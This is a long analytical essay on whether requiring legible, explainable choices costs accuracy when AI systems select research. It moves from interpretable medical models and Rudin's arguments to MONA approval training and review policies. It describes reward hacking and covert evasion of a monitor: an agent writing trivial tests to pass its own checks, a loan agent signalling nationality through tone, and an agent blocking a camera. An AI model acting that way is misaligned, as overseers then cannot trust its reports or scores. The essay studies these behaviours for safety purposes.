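In the mid-1990s, a group of medical researchers rejected their most accurate model for predicting pneumonia risk because nobody could understand how it worked. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, presented a readable model that was as accurate as opaque models on data from some of the same patients. It is the best-known case for the view that legibility and quality conflict less than people assume.

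The 1990s project predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared models by *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived (guessing scores 0.5). On one set of patients, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics, reached 0.77. On a second set, the gap was about 0.02.

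Another method in the project learned explicit rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the network had learned. For instance, it might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women if they had also received unusually aggressive care.

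### Adding up curves

Caruana and colleagues used the second set, 14,199 patients of whom about 11% died. Each patient had 46 recorded features, such as age, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one feature into a risk score, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map that scores two features together. The training algorithm first fitted the 46 curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much each improved the model and kept ten. The model is therefore 56 graphs whose scores a doctor can add up. A patient at the baseline risk of 10% has a score of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises the risk to about 23%.

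The team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of almost 300,000 patients.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

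The table leaves out the neural network. If it scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, its score was about 0.86, equal to the readable model's or slightly higher.

Some of the earlier loss in accuracy came from medical experts dividing age into bands, such as 40–54 and 55–63, for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the experts' bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

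The readmission model is hard to call readable because it has over 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues show only the six most important terms for each of three patients, and they report no test of whether doctors understood this model or the pneumonia model.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The new model learned the asthma pattern too, but this time the team could see it in one graph, and could set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, which the team suspects have the same cause as the asthma one.

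More data of the same kind would not have corrected the error. The records show how patients fared with the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how that person would fare without that care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the recorded outcomes predicts 5%, which would favor sending them home. A test on other patients from the same hospitals would confirm the 5%, so correcting the asthma term would probably make the model score slightly worse.

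This changes how we should judge the 1990s decision to refuse the neural network. The researchers gave up accuracy in predicting recorded deaths, but they may have given up none in predicting what would have happened to patients sent home on the network's advice.

Doctors could recognize the problem in the readable model only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. The model's risk curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, but cannot say whether the second is real. They warn that the curves show only correlations, and that retraining the model with a feature added or removed would change the curves for the other features.

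Research records probably contain similar misleading patterns. If funders supervise risky projects more closely, a model trained on the results may rate such projects as safe and recommend them to a laboratory that offers no supervision. A reviewer who knows how the projects were run could spot this error if the recommendation came with a written reason.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

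Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that people should build readable models from the start. The usual alternative is to build an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. Nobody would need the original if the explanation always matched it, and an explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one in ten of the original's decisions.

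An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of relying on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

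Her objection matters little for the proofs that Kim and Lee's translator writes, since readers can check them, but it applies to a justification written after a system has chosen a research direction.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because her team could read the results, they found errors in the data, and fixing those improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

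Her other main example is weaker. A three-rule model using age, sex and earlier offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a powerful opaque model could achieve.

She proposes banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. This rule would not reduce accuracy, because it would not apply when the readable model is worse. Her milder proposal would require organisations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

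### Many models that fit equally well

Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event. Breiman still thought that accuracy usually required complexity. Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

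The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. When outcomes are noisy, complex models partly fit the noise and do worse on new cases, so analysts move to simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. If it does, requiring a readable model increases error by at most that margin.

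With Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, Rudin had worked out when a simple, accurate model is likely to exist in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves one step of the argument, that noise increases the share of good models, for a standard form of linear regression. By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely when the set of good models is large, but it is not guaranteed for every dataset.

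Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics had all performed the same, and that a readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

### Tables, text and language models

The finding has held up against newer opaque models on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable additive model with modern opaque ones. The readable model scored 0.843, and the best opaque model scored 0.844. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque model took about 19 minutes.

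Readable models do not always match opaque ones. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), describes 16 drug-research tasks on which the best opaque method beat the main readable one by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls the loss limited, but an AUC gap close to 0.1 would be as large as the gap that worried the pneumonia researchers. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models fall behind when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

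Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, which fits the idea that many models can be nearly equal. The methods did rank clearly when the target was a number. The paper uses "interpretability tax" to mean the longer training time of methods that search for very compact models. It did not test opaque models, so it did not measure whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones.

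The evidence for readable models is less favourable on text, which includes research proposals. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) made language models pass their evidence through a list of concept scores before predicting. A person can inspect the scores, and the team checked that switching off the most important ones changed the prediction.

| Task | Measure | Opaque model | Model with concept scores |
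|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news into four topics | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Detect toxic comments | F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| Fill in a missing verb | First guess correct | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Fill in a missing verb | Correct word among top ten | 86.8% | 80.9% |

The loss was also clear when the model recognised fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones. It was far smaller when the team trained an opaque model first, froze it and then added the concept scores, much as Kim and Lee did with their solver. But a language model named the concepts afterwards, and Ranjbar and colleagues admit that some of the names are misleading, so the scores are less legible than a curve for age.

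Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with most of the models' internal connections fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal ability, but removing more connections also made the models less capable. The team expects that such models will never match the leading systems.

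They did find one flaw by reading a model. It estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The asthma curve likewise revealed a fault that opaque models shared.

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate language and vision, and attributes this to the lack of noise in these problems, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Predicting which research will succeed fits neither of her categories. The outcome is very noisy, which favours a simple judge, but the input is an argument in words, not a short list of measurements that a simple judge could add up. The emotion results suggest that noise alone is not enough for a simple model to do as well, because people presumably disagree about emotions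 too. I am therefore uncertain whether a readable judge of proposals could match the best opaque one.

### Near-ties among research proposals

A laboratory can apply the near-tie argument to research proposals even if the system that scores them is opaque. Suppose the system forecasts that its three best proposals are worth 10, 9.8 and 9.7, and reviewers find only the third convincing. Funding the third gives up 0.3, or 3% of the best proposal's forecast value. If the best proposal's forecast were 30 instead, funding the third would give up 20.3, or about two-thirds.

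The average loss from picking a proposal because it can be explained depends on the gap between forecasts, not between eventual results. Suppose each of two proposals has a 5% chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. One may succeed and the other fail, but both have an expected value of 10 when the laboratory has to choose, so it loses nothing on average by picking the one it can explain. Gaps between the top forecasts are also likely to be exaggerated, because the highest of a hundred uncertain forecasts probably ranks first partly by luck.

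However, even a long list of good candidates may not have a legible one near the top. Krenn and colleagues had 39 detector designs for neutron-star mergers that beat the baseline, but one lost half its sensitivity when it was simplified to make it easier to understand and build. If a system's advantage over people comes from cues it can't put into words, its convincing proposals may be much worse than its best ones, and the loss grows as reviewers accept fewer candidates.

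Nobody has measured how often research proposals are nearly tied, and Mule and colleagues deliberately left the closest pairs out of their data. A laboratory could check its own pool by having the system report two forecasts, one for the best proposal overall and one for the best proposal that reviewers accept. Rudin similarly proposes that companies report the accuracy of readable methods.

If a laboratory always settled ties in favour of the explainable proposal, it would collect results only on ideas it could already explain, and a system trained on those results would learn little about the others. This loss would not be visible in any single decision. When two proposals are nearly tied, the laboratory gives up little by funding either one, but funding the unexplained one produces a result it would otherwise never see.

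## Training on an overseer's approval instead of results

The explanation requirements described so far apply after a system has made its choice. A laboratory could instead reward the system during training for choices that an overseer considers sensible, whatever their results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed such a method, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

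MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, the cheating for a good score that training on results can encourage. Designers usually respond to reward hacking by spotting the bad behaviour and changing the reward, but this stops working once a system finds strategies that people can't understand well enough to judge. MONA removes the training signal that would have led the system to such a strategy, so the overseer doesn't have to spot it.

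### What each step gets credit for

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, so a system can learn to take a step now because it pays off later. MONA credits the action only with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is "myopic" because it ignores later rewards. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead. The overseer must give the approval without seeing what the action led to.

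Suppose an agent first chooses a research direction and then carries it out. The numbers in the table are invented, and the laboratory can't see the last column.

| Direction | Overseer's approval | Measured result | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar idea, fair test | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: odd idea, test that is too easy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C: odd idea, fair test | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

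Ordinary training credits choosing A with 1.1 and choosing B or C with 1.2, so the agent learns to choose B or C. MONA credits choosing A with 0.6 and choosing B or C with 0.3, so the agent learns to choose A. The agent trained with MONA avoids the worthless direction but also misses the best one, because B and C look the same to the overseer beforehand and score the same afterwards.

Which method does better depends on how often a surprising success is false, like B. If a share *q* of them are false, ordinary training yields an average real value of 0.9 − 0.8*q*, compared with 0.5 for MONA. With these numbers, MONA does worse than ordinary training only if fewer than half of the surprising successes are false.

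### Tests that were too easy to pass

In Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the code. A frozen copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A separate set of good tests, not used in training, measured real performance. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's reward also counted towards the test-writing step.

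Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, its tests all used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured reward, but MONA did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues plot both scores as curves without stating final figures.

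MONA gave the agent no reason to write thorough tests either, since the rating ignored coverage. It only preserved the agent's existing habits, which happened to be reasonable. The problems were also so easy for the model that the team had to instruct it to behave like a bad programmer to give it something to learn.

A second experiment is more relevant to written reasons. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored more, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries.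 It had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

The agent's summaries read like ordinary reasons, and a reviewer who checked each statement would have found little wrong. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though, because in one run the team accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone.

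### The blocked camera

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the intended result was one box in the hole. The agent could get both boxes in by first blocking the camera with one of them. The designers' scoring, which the agent never saw, gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for the second.

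Farquhar and colleagues released their data, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates, assuming that each hack put both boxes in the hole and leaving out the penalty for moves.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended | Average measured reward | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
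| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The team calculated the overseer's approval from the best intended way to play, so it was perfect. To imitate a worse overseer, they added random noise to the approval and varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps ahead that training takes into account. MONA has a horizon of one step.

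When approval was accurate, a planning horizon of one step was enough. As approval became noisier, agents with short horizons failed the task more often, and good performance required a longer horizon. If the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking. So training on approval reduces performance when the overseer's foresight is poor and the system can't plan far enough ahead to make up for it.

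The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, but designers of a real system would not know how complicated the hack is. A longer horizon is also not always better. Farquhar and colleagues give an artificial example in which a system that plans one step ahead earns 91 and one that plans two steps ahead earns −91.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real overseer would give. Two models estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. In the best run with this approval, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed the task. Heath attributes the failure to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. A poor approver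 could also explain it, and the experiment used the same toy grid. Farquhar and colleagues left mapping the trade-off in a realistic setting to later work, and the loss in performance on harder tasks still seems to be unmeasured.

### Gains that were never real

These experiments suggest that a laboratory can overestimate the legibility tax by measuring it with the score it used for training. Write M for the measured score, V for real value and H for the false part of the score, so that M = V + H. If 0 marks the system trained on results and 1 the system trained on approval, then

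M₀ − M₁ = (V₀ − V₁) + (H₀ − H₁).

In the grid, the measured tax is 0.91 points, nearly half of the original score. It is the sum of a real tax of −0.92 and a false gain of 1.83. The laboratory would lose nothing by giving up the false gain, and because the real tax is negative, it would be much better off.

The same could happen with research directions. An agent that chooses a direction, runs the experiments and decides how to measure success can drift towards directions with easy measures. Some of the AI research agents scored on results showed signs of this when they used their scores to recover the test labels. A judge trained on old citation records can't influence how many citations a paper received, so its false gains come from shortcuts in the measure, such as favouring popular topics. MONA doesn't prevent these, because it only stops a system from setting up rewards for its later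 steps.

A laboratory could estimate how much of the system's apparent advantage over people is false by scoring its choices on a measure not used in training, as the separate coding tests did. If the system still does better than people on that measure, its advantage is probably real.

Still, Farquhar and colleagues built each environment so that the surprising strategy was bad, and none included a direction like C in the earlier table. The experiments are therefore good evidence that false gains can be large, but they provide no evidence about how much real gain training on approval would lose.

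### When the overseer can't see the merit

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA will not learn excellent strategies that nobody can understand, just as they will not learn harmful ones. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to produce such a move. The reward in Go is winning, so there was no reward hacking to prevent. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the harm from reward hacking is still limited.

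A system trained on an overseer's approval can outperform the overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately estimate how well things would go if, after the system's next action, the overseer took over and finished the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that always takes the action with the highest total of immediate reward and this estimate does at least as well as the overseer would alone. The proof uses *policy improvement*, the standard result that choosing the best next step at every point, instead of the step the overseer would have taken, can't make things worse. If the overseer's estimates match a perfect player's, the system plays perfectly too.

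The system can therefore do better than its overseer by finding good steps that the overseer would not have thought of but can recognise, but it can't learn to take a step because of a later advantage that the overseer doesn't foresee. The proof also assumes accurate estimates, whereas a system trained for approval can drift towards whatever the overseer overrates, as happened with Lin and colleagues' fixed predictor.

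Approval training also hides the loss from requiring justifiable choices. When reviewers refuse a system's pick, the laboratory knows what it refused and can still test it. With approval training, the system gradually stops suggesting picks that reviewers would refuse. Reviewers then accept nearly everything, so the rejection cost in the earlier formula falls towards zero and the loss reappears as an accuracy cost. A laboratory that looked only at its acceptance rate would conclude that requiring reasons had done no harm.

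Better approval would reduce the loss, and Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to get it:

- An overseer who approves only steps that fit a plan they could carry out themselves is among the safest options, and the most restrictive.
- An overseer who judges whether a step looks useful, without having to complete the plan, can approve more. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
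- An overseer could ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a hired research team. The system's plans then have to make sense to the forecaster, and the overseer has to trust the forecaster.

By the same logic, a laboratory could presumably use a judge trained on past research outcomes to approve a new agent's plans, since the judge would not see how those plans turned out. That might bring back directions whose merit no person can see, but people would be trusting the judge without reasons, which is the original problem.

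The hacking returns when approval depends on results. In the loan experiment, the team gave each summary the reward that a frozen copy of the model earned when it used that summary to make a decision. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

Farquhar and colleagues also allow the system to explain its action before the overseer approves it, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent, more likely. Choosing a research direction can be a single step, so the system could hack its reward by arguing persuasively for a bad direction. Approval training therefore replaces the risk that the system learns to game the measure of results with the risk that it learns to please the overseer.

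### How reliable the approver is

The loss depends on how well overseers can judge a proposal before anyone carries it out. *TASTE*, the benchmark of AI safety proposals that Anthropic published in August 2026, gives some idea of how well they can. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer the questions, and the final set had three proposals for each of 45 questions.

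Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, the team had 92 pairs.

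To estimate human performance, the team compared these answers with scores from the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and found 77% agreement. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, according to Anthropic's summary of *TASTE*.

These figures cover only clear cases. The next table shows how often researchers agreed about proposals for the same question before the team picked out those cases.

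| Scores compared | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, and the last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. An overseer who has to approve or reject every proposal would mostly face cases where experienced researchers agree about as often as they would by chance.

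Researchers can each judge better than chance even when their agreement is low. If two people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to each being right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% corresponds to 87%. When choosing between two proposals, a judge with 62% accuracy gains about a quarter of what a perfect judge would gain over a coin toss, and one with 87% accuracy gains about three-quarters. But researchers from the same field probably share some mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

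Better explanations would settle only some of the disagreements. The team had a language model classify 129 of them by their main cause. In 32% of cases, somebody misread the proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. In 44%, the researchers disagreed about what would work or weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

AI systems have been worse approvers so far. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points because the test used only 92 pairs, so Fable 5 barely beats guessing.

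When Fable 5 saw the questions, it was right on 69% of pairs of proposals that answered different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question most directly, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 points on average. A system trained to win such a model's approval would probably learn to repeat the question back to it.

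Overseers may not always dislike novelty, though the medical school's reviewers disliked the most unusual proposals. In *TASTE*, the researchers tended to prefer proposals that models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51). But the benchmark contains few very strange ideas, because its makers chose proposals partly for their similarity to human-written ones.

In an earlier blind trial, the team entered two AI-written proposals, which it considered the best of 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The trial doesn't establish whether the selectors judged them correctly.

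*TASTE* has the same limitation on a larger scale. One of the ten researchers supplied about 40% of the right answers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Even if a model mastered the benchmark, a system trained on that model's approval would learn to avoid whatever the ten researchers overlook.

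## Requiring explanations only for high-stakes research choices

Approval training affects every choice a system makes, and so does a rule that every project needs a justification that reviewers accept. A laboratory could limit the damage with a *selective explanation requirement*, demanding reasons only for some choices, such as the most expensive, the most dangerous or those the system is least sure about. How much this helps depends on how much damage the full requirement does.

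### The price of a full requirement

Suppose a laboratory can fund 10 of 100 ideas whose quality is normally distributed. If the system ranks them perfectly, its ten picks are on average 1.75 standard deviations better than the average idea. If reviewers find a convincing explanation for only 60 of the ideas, and whether they find one is unrelated to quality, the laboratory funds the best 10 of those 60, and the average advantage falls to 1.50 standard deviations.

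A real system ranks imperfectly. If its scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, it picks the better of two random ideas about 63% of the time, and the two averages fall to 0.70 and 0.60. In general,

average quality of the picks = ρ × φ(*z*) / *s*,

where ρ is the correlation, *s* is the share of the eligible ideas that the laboratory funds, *z* is the cut-off that leaves that share of a normal distribution above it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The formula is exact for a very large pool and slightly too high for 100 ideas.

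| Ideas that reviewers find explainable | Average pick, perfect ranking | Average pick, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If reviewers reject 40 of the 100 ideas, the system's advantage falls by only a seventh, because the next-best ideas are nearly as good. The loss grows quickly once they reject most of the pool. When only ten ideas are left, the laboratory funds all of them, so the ranking makes no difference.

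Even a requirement that lowers the quality of the system's picks may leave the laboratory better off than it would be without the system. If people's own scores had a correlation of 0.2 with quality, their ten picks would average 0.35. The system's picks would still have a higher average as long as reviewers found more than about 22 of the 100 ideas explainable.

All of this assumes that explainable ideas are neither better nor worse than the rest. If reviewers could explain none of the ten best ideas but all of the next ten, the average under perfect ranking would be 1.04 instead of 1.50. When the ranking is imperfect, explainable ideas may instead be better than unexplainable ones with the same score, because a good explanation may contain information that the system missed. With a correlation of 0.4 and 60 explainable ideas, an advantage of about 0.25 standard deviations would offset the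 requirement's loss. If the ranking were perfect, explanations could add no information, and the requirement could only lower the average.

### When rejections pay for themselves

Nobody can observe quality in standard deviations, so a laboratory will probably count successes. Suppose 4 of a system's 10 picks would succeed. Reviewers reject 4 of the 10, including 1 that would have succeeded, and replace them with ideas that succeed 30% of the time. The laboratory keeps 3 successes and can expect another 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from the replacements, so its expected total rises from 4 to 4.2.

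The requirement helps when the rejected picks would have succeeded less often than their replacements, as in this example, where the rates are 25% and 30%. In the earlier formula for the tax, this is the case where R is below F and the rejection cost is negative. The number of rejections matters much less than which picks reviewers reject. If they had rejected four picks at random, they would have lost 1.6 successes and gained 1.2, for a total of 3.6.

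The gain in the example is small. Ten reviews produce 0.2 extra successes, so each extra success requires people to write and read 50 explanations. The rule also counts every success equally. If the rejected success were a breakthrough worth three ordinary successes, the value of the portfolio would fall from 6 to 4.2. The medical school's reviewers marked down the most unusual proposals, so panels may reject some of the largest successes, although nobody has shown this.

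A laboratory can estimate both success rates by funding a few of the rejected picks at random, but it will detect only large differences. Reliably telling a 25% success rate from 30% takes about 1,250 projects in each group, while telling 10% from 50% takes about 20. A laboratory could therefore find out if its requirement was doing great harm or great good. If the requirement was close to the break-even point, the laboratory could not tell which side it was on, but the answer would matter less.

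### Reviewing only the expensive projects

The most obvious way to be selective is to require explanations only for large projects and let the system choose the small ones. If two of ten projects take 70% of the budget, reviewing only those two cuts the number of reviews by 80% but leaves 70% of the money exposed to the rejection cost.

Suppose that each project's value is proportional to its budget, that reviewers reject 30% of what they read, and that each replacement is worth half as much as the project it replaces. Requiring explanations for every project then reduces the portfolio's value by 15%, and the cost-based requirement, which covers only the two expensive projects, reduces it by 10.5%. The cost-based requirement avoids four-fifths of the paperwork but less than a third of the loss. Its results also vary more by chance. There is a 49% chance that reviewers accept both projects,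 but a 42% chance that they reject exactly one, which moves 35% of the budget.

The stronger argument for selecting by cost is that it allows better reviews. In ten days, a reviewer can do ten one-day reviews or two five-day reviews. If the longer reviews make rejections more accurate, the rejected projects may end up with a lower success rate than their replacements. Few projects are expensive enough to justify the months that Adhikari's team spent studying one detector design.

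A cost threshold also changes what people and systems propose. If reviews start at $1 million, the laboratory will probably see many proposals for $900,000. A system trained on how often its picks go ahead could learn to split an expensive direction into cheap steps. That may be fine if someone looks at the results between steps.

### Reviewing only where a rejection would change the decision

A laboratory could instead require explanations when the system is unsure. The journal-tier judges' confidence tracked their accuracy well enough to make this plausible, and the laboratory could use the break-even rule to set the threshold.

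The reviewers in the example rejected one of the four future successes and three of the six future failures. They were therefore twice as likely to reject a failure as a success, so a rejection halves the odds that a pick will succeed. If the system gives a pick a 60% chance of success, a rejection cuts its odds from 3:2 to 3:4, or a 43% chance. That is still better than a replacement's 30%, so the laboratory should fund the pick whatever the reviewers think, and reviewing it wastes time. A rejected pick with a 40% chance falls to 25%, so there the laboratory should follow the reviewers. The laboratory should fund a rejected pick only if the system gave it more than a 46% chance.

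This calculation assumes that reviewers know something the system has not already taken into account. If they object to weaknesses that have already lowered the forecast, a rejection adds little information and the dividing line moves down.

This approach also needs honest forecasts. A system that can skip reviews by sounding sure has an incentive to exaggerate if its training rewards getting projects funded. Scoring every forecast against the result reduces that incentive. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a system that estimates a 40% chance of success has an expected score of 0.48 if it reports 40% and 0.56 if it reports 60%. But the score is available only once the result is known, which takes years for some research, and a system trying to mislead its overseers might accept a worse score.

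Confidence is also a poor guide to importance. Besides unfamiliar ideas, this rule sends reviewers long shots, because a direction with a 5% chance of an enormous payoff will always fall below the confidence threshold.

### A small trial before a large commitment

When reviewers can't judge an argument, they may learn more from a small experiment. Suppose that 40 of 100 picks would succeed, and that a trial using a tenth of a full project's resources passes 80% of the picks that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The table compares this trial with the reviewers from the earlier example. It measures resources in units of one full project and doesn't count the reviewers' time.

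| Screening | Successes kept | Full projects run | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers judge the explanations | 30 | 60 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Small trial | 32 | 44 | 54 | 1.7 |

With these invented figures, running a trial is better than relying on reviewers as long as the trial costs less than a fifth of the project. A trial also works the same way whether everybody or nobody can explain the idea.

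Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a version of this at the California Institute of Technology in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. Their AI agents designed and ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. The score combined the robot's success rates at six obstacle densities, with more weight on crowded rooms. The agents trained each design once, and repeated the training from two more random starting points only if the first result looked promising.

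A single run can mislead. The team's intervals on three-run averages extended about 0.6 to 2.4 points either side, and some of the gains they were looking for were no larger than that. A design that scores well by luck gets two more runs, which will probably expose it, but designs that score badly are dropped after one. One run was enough to show that a design had failed when it scored 8 out of 100, against a starting point of 63. But a good design that happened to score two points too low would also be dropped without a repeat.

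Trials also favour ideas that show results early and at small scale. One of the weak-to-strong methods in the Anthropic study did well on small models but gained almost nothing on Sonnet 4.0, and some ideas presumably do little on small models but work well on large ones. A telescope or a ten-year cohort study may have no small version to try.

The same approach can help with safety. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The dangers of large runs may differ from those of small ones, so a small run that shows no problems is weaker evidence of safety than a successful small run is of a project's promise.

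### Writing down the prediction first

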